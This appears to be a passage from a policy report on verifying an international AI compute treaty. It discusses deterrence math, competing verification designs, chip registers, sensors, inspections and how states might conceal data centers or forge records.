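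The argument about unreliable data also applies to a monitor who sees a warm building, receives a smelter's production records, and has to decide whether to believe them. Geist and Blumenthal point out that software for detecting fakes must learn from genuine examples, which a hider can spoil by adding artificial-looking features to real signals. A state could do the same with the records of its legal data centers, although inspectors might treat strange records as a reason to visit.

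Geist also argues that hiders have an advantage because they know their own systems and can test countermeasures on them. But a hider also needs to know what the monitors detect. A treaty violator, like a state that jams a foreign satellite, cannot see the monitors' results and may get no feedback until inspectors arrive.

Peacetime also changes what each side has to achieve. An attacker hoping to disarm a nuclear rival must find nearly all of its launchers within minutes or hours, so a little confusion can be enough to protect them. A treaty monitor can spend months on one building, and a single confirmed site may be enough to prove cheating. But the monitor also has to persuade other governments, and the hider can still use confusion to make that harder.

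Armies are preparing for a contest in which neither side wins permanently. Defense One (2025) reports that a Chinese air force drone regiment added real and fake targets to its exercises in August 2023 for pilots to tell apart. The Chinese military's newspaper has also warned commanders against relying too much on technology and recommended adding deception to simulations to teach commanders when to overrule the AI.

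### How much detection is enough

A treaty does not need certain detection if being caught would cost a cheater enough. Suppose a state would gain G from an undetected violation and lose L if others caught it in time to deny it the gain. On average, cheating is a bad bet if the chance of detection is greater than:

G ÷ (G + L)

To deter a state whose gain and loss are equal, monitors need a detection chance of more than 50%. They need 9% if the loss is ten times the gain, and 91% if the gain is ten times the loss. The 6% chance from 20 inspections and one sensor would deter only a state that had about 15 times as much to lose as to gain.

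Governments rarely know G or L, and a leader may be willing to gamble on poor odds. The formula also assumes that other states punish only states that cheat. False alarms waste inspections, and they can also weaken deterrence, because if innocent states were often punished by mistake, complying would offer less protection and cheating would look better by comparison.

Detection also has to come early enough. Daley writes that discovering a forbidden run after the model has been trained and copied "provides information, not a warning". A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents using 16-bit arithmetic would need about eight months to reach the highest training limit in the draft treaties. If monitors had a 20% chance of finding the site each year, they would have a 14% chance of finding it in that time. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents could pass the strictest limit in a little over two days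 using the same arithmetic, and monitors would have about a one in 700 chance of catching that run in progress.

Monitors have more time to find a site if they can detect its construction as well as its operation. If the larger site took 18 months to build, and construction was as easy to detect as operation, they would have a 38% chance of finding it before the run ended. If governments then needed six months to inspect the site and agree on a response, monitors would have to find it six months earlier, and their chance of doing so would be 31%. A faster response can therefore help as much as a better sensor. If governments argued for as long as they did over the Krasnoyarsk radar, the run would end before they acted, even if monitors had found the site early.

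The cheater must also expect a response if caught. Koopmanschap and Barten end their analysis at detection, without saying what response should follow or what would make it a deterrent. Daley wants the parties to agree in advance on what counts as a serious breach and on graduated consequences, such as more intrusive inspections or the loss of access to each other's markets. Such penalties would work best against a state that depends on foreign trade or chips.

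Security concerns limit how much access monitors can demand, even when more access would improve detection. Lamberth and Scharre (2023) quote the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that enough transparency to reassure one side can also show it weaknesses to exploit in a war. For example, a state might accept a 60% chance of detecting a violation because reaching 80% would mean opening its military data centers to a rival.

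The required level is therefore partly a political choice, as it was in the dispute over three or seven inspections. Daley gives another example from the test ban debate. A state could muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a very large cavity. Critics of the ban assumed this would be easy and treated any remaining chance of evasion as unacceptable. Supporters stressed how hard it would be to dig such a cavity without leaving other evidence.

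### When rivals would accept monitoring

Daley considers an agreement between the United States and China that would require each to declare large training runs in advance and let the other monitor them. It would not cap what either could build. Its purpose would be to reduce the chance of a dangerous surprise, and Daley thinks both governments might want this under three conditions:

- Both expect AI development to continue.
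- Neither expects a small, temporary lead to become a lasting monopoly.
- The cost of an emergency effort to catch up would be greater than the benefit of secrecy.

A country that expected permanent dominance from its lead would be unlikely to accept such monitoring, and better sensors would not change that.

How long a lead is likely to last also affects how good the sensors must be. If a lead is temporary, a successful violation gains a state only a limited advantage, and a moderate chance of detection may deter it. If the winner could dominate permanently, the gain might be worth 100 times any penalty, and monitors would need a detection chance above 99%, which none of the methods for finding hidden data centers comes close to providing.

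## Verification designs tested against deception

Three detailed published designs for verifying an AI treaty combine searches for hidden data centers with chip records, inspectors and monitoring equipment inside data centers. Nobody has built any of them, so researchers can only argue about how well they would work against a government that hides chips, forges evidence or interferes with sensors.

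### Three designs

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, drawing partly on interviews with 18 experts. They intend each layer to be capable of detecting violations without the other five:

- **Chip security features** make AI chips keep signed logs of their own work.
- **Network taps** record a sample of the data passing between chips, which monitors compare with the work the owner has declared.
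- **Analog sensors** measure power use and other physical quantities, while separate trusted computers rerun parts of the declared work.
- **Whistleblower programs** protect and reward employees who report violations.
- **Interviews** give monitors a chance to notice contradictions in what employees tell them.
- **National intelligence** covers spying, hacking and signals intelligence.

Baker and colleagues count satellite images as only one of 15 supplements, all of which they consider too narrow or too easy to get around. They still see an indirect benefit in satellites, because a state that built data centers under water to avoid detection from space might have to hire one of the few firms with experience of such work, and the firm's employees could reveal the project. If satellites found nothing, monitors would still have chip tracking and human sources.

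The six layers back each other up less than their number suggests. Monitors cannot attach a tap or a meter to a machine they have not found, and older chips lack the necessary security features. To find chips that a state hid before the treaty began, monitors would therefore depend mostly on old sales records and the three layers that involve people, and a small, loyal and isolated staff could defeat all three of those layers.

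Ben Harack and colleagues at the University of Oxford concentrate on a different problem in *Verification for International AI Governance*. They ask how a government could prove what its data centers have computed without revealing its secrets. Their scheme has four steps:

1. Equipment in the owner's data center produces hashes of the code and data behind each computation. The monitors receive only these hashes.
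2. The owner later sends the original code and data, in encrypted form, to a neutral data center that both sides have built and guard.
3. Computers there confirm that the data match the hashes, then run tests that the monitors have kept secret.
4. Only the test results leave the building.

Security features in some existing AI chips could produce the hashes, as could new devices added to the network. Satellites and spies would show the broad outline of a rival's activities, such as its investment in power supplies, which would make it riskier to leave a site undeclared. If they missed a secret site, the neutral data center could still check declared work, but it would receive no hashes from that site.

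Scher and colleagues propose moving nearly all AI chips into declared, monitored sites. Each party would have 120 days to find every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents and submit a register of the chips. It would update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Broken chips would stay on the register until monitors certified their destruction, so an owner could not divert working chips by reporting them as failures.

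Satellites matter more in this design than in the other two because they, along with sales records, power data and informants, would help find existing sites during the first 120 days. If a site went undetected, factory monitoring would still keep new chips from reaching it, but its operators could go on using the chips they already had.

The designs also target violations of very different sizes. Baker and colleagues consider the use of thousands of chips for several months, while Scher and colleagues worry about anything above 16 H100-equivalents. A system that works as Baker and colleagues intend could therefore still miss most violations of the stricter treaty. Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed eight proposals, including these three, and found that they focus more on monitoring known chips than on finding hidden ones.

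### How the components compare

| Component | Against hidden sites or chips | Against false evidence | Against interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations and baseline counts | Miss whatever nobody declares | Random tests expose dummies | Little to jam |
| Chip-factory monitoring | Strong while few factories exist | Counts at several stages expose false records | Inspectors can replace failed cameras |
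| On-site inspectors | See only the places they may enter | Can test machines directly | Host can delay or refuse entry |
| Sealed cameras | Cover only declared sites | Vulnerable to substituted video | Lost pictures raise an alarm |
| Power and network meters | Cover only declared sites | Vulnerable to imitation loads and disguised traffic | Lost readings raise an alarm |
| Challenge inspections | Can reach an undeclared site once someone suspects it | Decoys waste visits | Host can delay or veto them |
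| Whistleblowers | Can reveal sites that sensors miss | False tips waste time | Threats and isolation can silence them |
| Jointly run sensors | Same physical limits as national satellites | Every party receives the same original data | Every party learns of the interference |

**Baseline counts** are fairly easy to protect against fakes, because monitors need to test only a random sample of servers:

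Chance of finding a fake = 1 − (1 − share of fakes)^(number tested)

If 2% of a site's servers were dummies, testing 150 would give a 95% chance of finding at least one. The test has to include turning the servers on, because dummies allegedly fooled the auditors who counted servers in the Supermicro case. Even a perfect test of registered servers would not find any that were missing from the register.

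**Chip factories** are the hardest place to deceive monitors, as long as only a few factories make advanced chips. One precedent is a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which for 13 years let inspectors watch the gates of former missile factories, weigh large vehicles as they left, and x-ray some of them. A missile needs a large truck, but a worker could carry several AI chips in a backpack, so chip inspectors would have to work inside the factory. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) suggest using cameras and counting components by hand at several stages of production. Forged production records would then have to match the inspectors' own counts to escape detection.

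### Monitoring inside a declared site

Inspectors could start work without new technology. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates their visits as "currently deployable", but notes that they are labor-intensive and do not provide continuous monitoring. Permanent posts would provide it, but keeping two inspectors on duty around the clock at each site takes about ten people, so 1,000 sites would need about 10,000 inspectors. The IAEA has only a few hundred. This is one reason Scher and colleagues would require parties to merge their sites if there are too many to monitor.

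**Sealed cameras** would reduce the number of inspectors needed. The IAEA already uses more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals at nuclear facilities. AI could make a convincing video of an undisturbed server hall, but a forger would also have to get it into the system. A camera that signed its pictures inside a sealed case would block most attempts if inspectors occasionally checked the case and what was in front of the lens. Cutting the camera's power would be easier, but monitors would notice immediately.

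**Power meters** can show whether a site uses more electricity than its declared work requires, but they are less useful for proving that every chip is accounted for. If a site has 100,000 H100-equivalents and the meters can account for 98% of its computing, 2,000 H100-equivalents remain unaccounted for. At half their theoretical 16-bit speed, these could exceed the strictest draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 12 days, but would need more than 30 years to reach 10²⁷. The meters could therefore be adequate for a treaty with a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP but nearly useless for one with a limit of 10²⁴.

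An owner could also move chips to a secret site and run electric heaters at the declared site to keep its power consumption steady. A chip count would expose this even if the meter readings looked normal, which is a good reason to use both checks.

**Network taps** are harder to design. Baker and colleagues would ideally record traffic between individual AI chips, but that requires redesigning the hardware around them. Monitors also couldn't use encrypted traffic unless the owner shared the key. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes the simpler approach of tapping only the cables that enter and leave a cluster. The taps hash everything that passes, and monitors can later demand the original data for private checks.

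The design is meant to stop an owner from secretly sending out the results of forbidden work. An owner might still hide a message in the timing of the signals or in the address information attached to the data, so the design includes a gateway that erases such patterns. It does not stop someone from carrying a hard drive out of the building, which guards and searches at the door would have to prevent.

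Monitors could check a random sample of records instead of all of them. If a forbidden run left 500 recognizable records and monitors checked a random 1% of all records, they would have a 99% chance of selecting at least one from the run. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, uses this kind of reasoning. A government that wants to hide its cheating must avoid detection every time, so it is easier to deter than an attacker who doesn't mind being noticed.

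According to the draft, cheaters also have the advantage of being able to practice attacks on copies of the monitoring equipment. If a network tap's design were published, a state could test attacks on a copy at home until one worked reliably, which it cannot do with a foreign satellite. Baker and colleagues suggest publishing some design details so that outside experts can find flaws, and keeping others secret so that cheaters cannot prepare for everything.

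### Reaching undeclared sites

**Challenge inspections** let inspectors check a suspicion against physical evidence. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the host must admit inspectors within 24 hours of a decision to inspect. Meanwhile, officials from another party may watch the site and search departing people and vehicles.

A day is not enough time to remove a large data center unnoticed. Ten thousand H100s fill about 1,250 eight-chip servers, which together weigh around 160 metric tons. But an owner could erase the training records within minutes, so inspectors might find the chips without learning what the chips had been used for. The chips alone would still prove a violation, because this treaty bans large unmonitored clusters whatever their purpose.

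The weak point is the decision to inspect. Every challenge inspection needs a consensus of the treaty's Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China, so each could veto an inspection on its own territory. A veto would increase suspicion but would not produce evidence that could persuade other governments. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it. Even so, no member is known to have requested a challenge inspection in that treaty's first 25 years.

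The draft also allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in each party's territory, so monitors need good leads before they use one.

**Whistleblowers** could provide such leads, and jamming does not affect them. The draft treaty offers them and their families asylum, cancels nondisclosure agreements that would silence them, and makes retaliation a violation. Baker and colleagues also propose regular in-person meetings between employees and monitors, so that a government could not easily block every channel.

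How well this works depends heavily on how many people are involved. Published lists of contributors name 287 people for OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. If each of 300 people had a one in 500 chance of reporting a secret project in a given year, monitors would have a 45% chance of hearing from at least one. If AI reduced the staff to 50, the chance would fall to 10%. These odds are illustrative. A government would also choose the 50 for their loyalty, which would lower the chance further.

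AI could also produce large numbers of false tips. Before using an inspection on a tip, monitors would have to ask for details they could check, such as coordinates, serial numbers or a supplier's name.

**Jointly run sensors** could settle some arguments about forged images, though they would be no better than national ones at seeing through a roof. The Treaty on Open Skies, which took effect in 2002, let members fly unarmed aircraft with agreed cameras over one another's territory. The observed state could check the aircraft and send its own people on the flight, and every member could obtain the images. The United States left in 2020 and Russia in 2021, and China never joined. A joint satellite could likewise give all parties the same original data. But the observed state would know the satellite's schedule and capabilities, so national satellites would still be better for observing it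 by surprise.

### Combining the components

**A verification system should combine components that fail for different reasons.** A second satellite service would help less than a chip register, because the same roof would block the view of both satellites.

**Monitors could count chips before owners disperse them.** Governments could copy sales records and save satellite images during negotiations, before owners had a strong reason to hide anything. Scher and colleagues consider a staged schedule, with ten days to declare sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents and another 30 days for those above 10,000. This would let monitors start with the easiest sites, but it would give owners of smaller clusters more time to move them.

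**A treaty should treat interference as a violation but allow for accidents.** A hash may fail to match because someone cheated, a memory chip malfunctioned or the software had a bug. If monitors checked a million records a day and wrongly flagged one in ten million, they would get about 36 false alarms a year. A treaty that treated each one as cheating would soon collapse, but excusing every mismatch would let cheaters pass off violations as errors.

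Baker and colleagues suggest that monitors respond gradually, first asking for an explanation, then investigating, then demanding more access, and finally requiring a pause in computing or imposing limited penalties. Under the draft treaty, if monitors cannot establish that chips are complying, the owner must switch them off and let monitors confirm that they stay off, so an owner would gain little by breaking a meter. Jamming a satellite from outside a site calls for a different remedy, such as an automatic right to inspect the area.

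**Satellite images should guide inspections.** A clear image can show a new building or justify a visit, but a lack of suspicious images does not prove a country has no secret sites. Satellites can also watch for trucks while inspectors travel, although several hours may pass between images. Compliance decisions should rest mainly on chip counts and direct tests, which are harder to defeat with a disguise.

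### A ban on hiding data centers

The draft by Scher and colleagues repeats the ABM Treaty's bans on interference and deliberate concealment almost word for word. But it omits that treaty's exception for existing construction practices, so it is unclear how the concealment ban would apply to ordinary roofs and indoor equipment.

A clause written for data centers could be more specific:

1. No party may jam, spoof, dazzle or damage sensors that monitor the agreement. Each party registers radars and other transmitters that could disturb them accidentally.
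2. No party may cover, bury or disguise the cooling, power or exhaust equipment of a data center above the size limit without giving notice and letting inspectors see it first.
3. No party may supply forged images, false records or decoys to mislead monitors about a data center.
4. No party may ask satellite companies to withhold images of data centers, except for a short, fixed delay.

The third rule is needed because the word "concealment" may not cover a false invoice or a dummy server. The fourth rule deals with the method that blocked the most images during the 2026 Iran war without affecting any satellite.

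The hardest word to define is "deliberate". A company might weaken a signature for legitimate reasons, by installing screens to reduce noise, building underground for protection from drones, or piping its waste heat to nearby homes. A rule based on intent would let a state copy Amazon's standard design, which has no obvious outdoor fans, and claim a similar reason, while a rule based on effect could make Amazon's existing buildings illegal.

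Requiring advance notice avoids part of this problem. The owner could choose almost any design, as long as inspectors recorded the equipment before a wall or roof hid it. Monitors would have to prove only that the owner had failed to give notice, not the owner's motive. The treaty would also need a deadline for declaring existing buildings.

Another difficulty is that a monitor may have to enter a covered building to tell whether it exceeds the size limit. The treaty could instead apply the notice rule to any building with, for example, more than one megawatt of cooling, but this would include many hospitals and supermarkets. It could exempt common building types, but violators could then disguise data centers as those types.

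### Military and commercial secrets

Inspectors who can identify forbidden training may also learn how a rival builds its models or uses them in weapons. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues that this would change little for AI companies because foreign governments can already steal their secrets. Employees change jobs and discuss discoveries on internal message boards, and spies can bribe insiders or break into networks.

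This argument is stronger for commercial secrets than for military ones. Even against companies, theft may fail or obtain only some of the secrets, whereas the commentary's proposal would give inspectors from both countries direct access to messages, code and records of computing use. A government might accept some theft as unavoidable and still refuse to open its military data centers.

The Oxford scheme would reveal much less, since monitors would receive only hashes and test results. But the neutral data center would hold both sides' secrets and become an obvious target for spies. Scher and colleagues would allow less physical access and more automated monitoring at sensitive sites. They acknowledge that other parties might consider this unfair. This exception would also give a cheater a reason to label a forbidden project as sensitive.

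Harack and colleagues also recommend research on data centers in shipping containers that militaries could move to undisclosed locations after monitors had checked them. The secrecy might protect them from attack. But if states could legally keep these locations secret, finding a secret data center would no longer prove a violation, and monitors would have to establish that its chips were the ones they had checked.

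### Unfinished hardware and hidden chips

The equipment for most technical checks is not ready. Harack and colleagues judge that governments could not verify rules on data center computing today, but could after five years of serious effort. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a small engineering team could build a demonstration device in a few months. Testing the device against an intelligence agency and installing it in thousands of buildings would take longer.

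Existing chip security has a poor record. Baker and colleagues cite a graduate student who used a laptop in 2020 to break an Intel security module that had a high security certification. Manufacturers cannot repair some flaws after making a chip, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Using separate devices would avoid replacing the chips, but each device would still need protection against tampering.

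Scher and Thiergart reply that physical access can often substitute for missing technology. One option is to limit the connections between groups of chips. For example, 128 chips could have fast links to one another but only a slow link to the outside, enough to send text to users but too slow for ordinary distributed training. Inspectors could check the cables without reading the owner's code. This limit would be less effective against newer training methods that exchange data less often. Switching chips off is the simplest alternative, but it also stops permitted work.

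None of this helps with chips that a state hid before joining. MIRI guesses that 10,000 to 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring, which would leave even a successful treaty with an incomplete count at the start. Some of the hidden chips would wear out, but MIRI knows of no good estimate of how quickly.

Improving algorithms could easily outweigh those losses. If half the hidden chips failed over five years while the computation needed for a given capability fell by two-thirds each year, the remaining chips could do about 120 times as much useful training as the full stock could at the start. A baseline count therefore becomes much less useful unless the treaty also slows algorithmic progress.

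### Falling thresholds

Scher and colleagues would ban research that makes general AI models much cheaper to train, along with work on more efficient chips and some kinds of distributed training. Average rates of progress can hide sudden jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind most modern language models, cut the computation needed about sevenfold on its own.

Chip controls would not prevent most of this research. MIRI cites a study in which about two-thirds of recent innovations needed less computing speed than 16 H100s provide. About two-thirds also used less than 10²² FLOP for their experiments, which is below the draft treaty's monitoring limit. Monitors would have to track people and their work through interviews, employment records and auditors inside former AI companies.

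The draft would also let inspectors check the code of training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP against a list of approved methods. A new method would be a sign of banned research. These checks would make it harder to test discoveries from such research at a larger scale on declared chips, but a state with hidden chips could test them on those.

MIRI estimates that removing the top 500 AI researchers might slow AI progress to a third of its current rate, but calls this a gut estimate. Even if it is right, watching those 500 people would become less useful as AI took over their work. Lowering the treaty's computing limits every year would avoid relying on watching researchers, but monitors would have to find ever smaller sites.

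### Political will or technology

Researchers disagree about the main obstacle to a treaty. MIRI writes that verification is "more blocked on political will" than on physical impossibility. AI Frontiers goes further, arguing that the United States and China could start verification as soon as their leaders agreed to open their AI companies to each other's inspectors. Those companies already keep detailed logs of their experiments, which the inspectors could search using AI.

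The argument is convincing for a company that both governments know about and have opened to inspectors, but weaker for a secret project whose staff never use the company's systems. According to AI Frontiers, chip producers' records would show how many chips exist, with satellites and electricity data as additional precautions. But production totals do not show where resold or smuggled chips went.

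Baker and colleagues put more weight on technology. They think that monitors could start using human sources with little preparation, but that cheaters could probably get around the technical layers until research makes substantial progress. Harack and colleagues expect verification to need both technical work and political commitment. Koopmanschap and Barten assess only technical feasibility, and warn that legal, commercial and sovereignty disputes could stop verification before it reaches its technical limits.

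A commenter on MIRI's post objected that even if governments reached an agreement, well-funded drug cartels might buy unused chips and hire AI researchers who had lost their jobs. MIRI conceded that the problem was not trivial, but replied that most chips would still have legal uses and that governments would act against smuggling and recruitment as they do with other dangerous weapons.

Political will can make up for much unfinished equipment if both governments sincerely want inspections to succeed. But a government that signs a treaty while planning to cheat might welcome inspectors at every declared site and keep them away from one hidden site, where neither its public cooperation nor a better network tap would help. Technology can also affect political will, because a government is more likely to accept monitoring that does not expose its secrets.
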